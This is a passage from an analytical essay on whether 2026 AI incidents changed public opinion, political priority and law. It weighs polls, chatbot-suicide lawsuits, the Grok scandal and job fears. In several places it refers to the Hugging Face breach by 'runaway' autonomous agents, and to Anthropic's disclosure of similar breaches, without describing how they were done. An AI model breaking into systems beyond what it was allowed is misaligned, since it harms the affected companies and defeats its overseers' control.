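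YouGov's own comparison is more useful because it divides the public by ideology. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026 among liberals, while it went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. Both groups could follow the same news about the Hugging Face breach, so either the breach had little to do with the change or the two groups took different lessons from it. President Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have discouraged his supporters from worrying.

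### Attention

The incidents came so close together that the attention each one drew is hard to measure separately. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, METR published its findings in late August, and the calls for a slowdown followed two weeks later. A count of news stories or searches after each incident would partly reflect attention to the earlier ones.

By September, AI news had a large audience. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development. But people may exaggerate how closely they follow the news, and the question was about the companies' calls, not the July break-in. A better way to test whether people were tiring of chatbot scandals would be to check whether the Grok scandal drew as much coverage in its first weeks as the Raine lawsuit had months earlier, although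 the differences between the two harms would complicate even this comparison.

### Priority

AI was a minor political issue at the start of 2026. It ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a January survey of 8,559 Americans, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year (Blue Rose Research, 2026). In June, people in Britain most often named the cost of living, the health service and the economy as important issues, according to the ONS. In a discussion published by The Argument before the breach, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter more to voters.

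AI ranks much higher in Chapman University's annual survey of fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that the harm AI might do to politics ranked third and the harm it might do to the economy seventh. But Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* notes that Chapman had never asked about AI before, so nobody knows where those fears would have ranked in 2025. The interviews also took place in the spring, before the Hugging Face incident. A high ranking doesn't necessarily mean that people want politicians to put AI ahead of the price of food.

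By the autumn, candidates were campaigning on AI. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, drawing on *The Washington Post*, describes AI and data centres as important issues in the race for governor of Ohio and the Senate races in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the Trump administration, especially over its support for data centres. These campaigns are weak evidence that the incidents raised AI's priority, because voters can oppose a data centre over noise or electricity bills without having heard of any AI incident.

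Neither party had made AI its own issue, either. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll in which 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few people thought Democrats or Republicans had an advantage on it. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important task for the government. The poll asked about this directly, and direct questions tend to produce high figures, as they did for pollution in the 1970s.

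### Laws, inquiries and promises

Deaths linked to chatbots had direct effects on law. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. State senator Steve Padilla introduced it three months after Garcia filed her lawsuit, and she campaigned for it. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they check their chatbots' effects on children. Within days, Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified at a Senate hearing. As with Mothers Against Drunk Driving, bereaved parents could explain the problem to legislators in person.

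The Grok scandal mainly sped up work that had already begun. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, and ministers brought into force an offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent. Parliament had passed that offence the year before.

The Hugging Face breach had a weaker legal effect in its first months. SB 53, California's law on reporting serious AI safety incidents, had taken effect on 1 January 2026, about six months before the breach. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon both called for federal action, but The Straits Times reported in September that their calls had produced little, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

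Companies and the White House offered promises instead. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which nobody can enforce in court. According to ABC News, Trump said the companies had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. ABC links the political debate to the technology leaders' warnings, so the accord is at best indirect evidence of the breach's influence.

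In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Trump still favoured fast development, and his administration had already tried to override state AI laws. This gap between public opinion and policy resembles the one over American gun laws, except that most Republican voters also say AI is moving too fast.

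### Jobs, electricity and warnings

Fear for jobs explains some of the change in opinion better than the incidents do. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. On a similar question, Quinnipiac found a rise from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

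Average concern in Pew's surveys has been steady in recent years, but *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows a large rise among adults under 30 and a fall among people aged 50 to 64. The table gives the paper's figures for August 2024 and June 2026.

| Age | More concerned than excited | Expect fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% to 55% | 61% to 73% |
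| 30–49 | 47% to 51% | 66% to 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% to 47% | 69% to 72% |
| 65 and over | 59% to 59% | 58% to 63% |

The two changes follow the same order across the four age groups. Concern rose most in the group where pessimism about jobs rose most, and it fell in the group where that pessimism rose least. With only four groups this could be a coincidence, and young people may have other reasons to worry, such as being closer in age to the teenagers in the chatbot lawsuits. But an explanation based on incidents alone would also have to account for the drop in concern among people in their fifties, who were reading the same news.

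RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll from early 2026 in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, while 21 percent named job losses. In October, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres, according to ABC News. A data centre is a permanent reminder of AI for people who live near it.

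Capability gains probably caused part of the 2023 jump in concern, but the evidence on whether experience with AI makes people more afraid is mixed. Marketplace reports that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. Yet young adults, many of whom use chatbots, have become more negative about AI faster than any other age group.

The warnings of September 2026 are the most likely cause of any rise in concern that month. An Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger of extinction, and his colleague Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its results to that week's warnings. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four Britons told the pollster Opinium they had stopped using AI or were using it less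 because of the warnings. But people are often wrong about why they changed a habit, and American figures suggest that some people had cut back before the warnings. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 16 percent of Americans surveyed in February and March had not used AI in the past month, and the center's June and July survey found 21 percent.

The effects of warnings and incidents are hard to separate, because the Hugging Face breach may have prompted some of the warnings or made people more willing to believe them. If so, the breach affected opinion through the executives and researchers who talked about it, as Kasperson and his colleagues would expect. Evidence from other countries also suggests that interpretation matters. The Insider describes a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries in which negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States,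 Egypt and the Palestinian territories.

### A trigger or one more incident?

The Hugging Face incident looks most like a trigger inside the AI industry. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed breaches that went back to April, just as old complaints about Toyotas came to light because of the Saylor crash. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face disclosure led to Anthropic's, though Anthropic might have published its findings anyway. Within two months, the heads of two leading AI companies had publicly called for a slower pace.

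The public seems to have treated Hugging Face as just another AI incident. Opinion about the pace of AI was the same in late July as in May, and expectations of harm in daily life were the same in September as in March. Runaway agents did not become the main worry either. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. In ABC's October poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, more than for any other danger ABC reported. Hugging Face may have contributed to that, but there is no earlier poll to compare it with, and people feared hacking long before AI agents could do it.

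There is also little sign that the breach drew fresh attention to suicides linked to chatbots or to fake images. Most people might see a suicide, a fake image of a schoolgirl and the hacking of a technology company as three separate problems, though a campaigner could argue that all of them came from companies releasing or testing products too early. Defective tyres became a single scandal only after reporters showed that the crashes shared a cause, and the AI incidents have no equally obvious common cause.

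By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face breach. AI had hardly left the news, so nobody could yet tell whether concern would stay high once coverage faded. The polls could also have missed small changes, because most sampled only one or two thousand people and asked about AI in general. Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable surveys about AI are rare. Pew has run one of the few every summer since 2023. If the share of respondents who are more concerned than excited is still about 52 percent in the summer of 2027, the breach will have had little lasting effect on that measure. If the share is much higher, researchers will still have to work out how much of the rise came from the breach and how much from fear of losing jobs.
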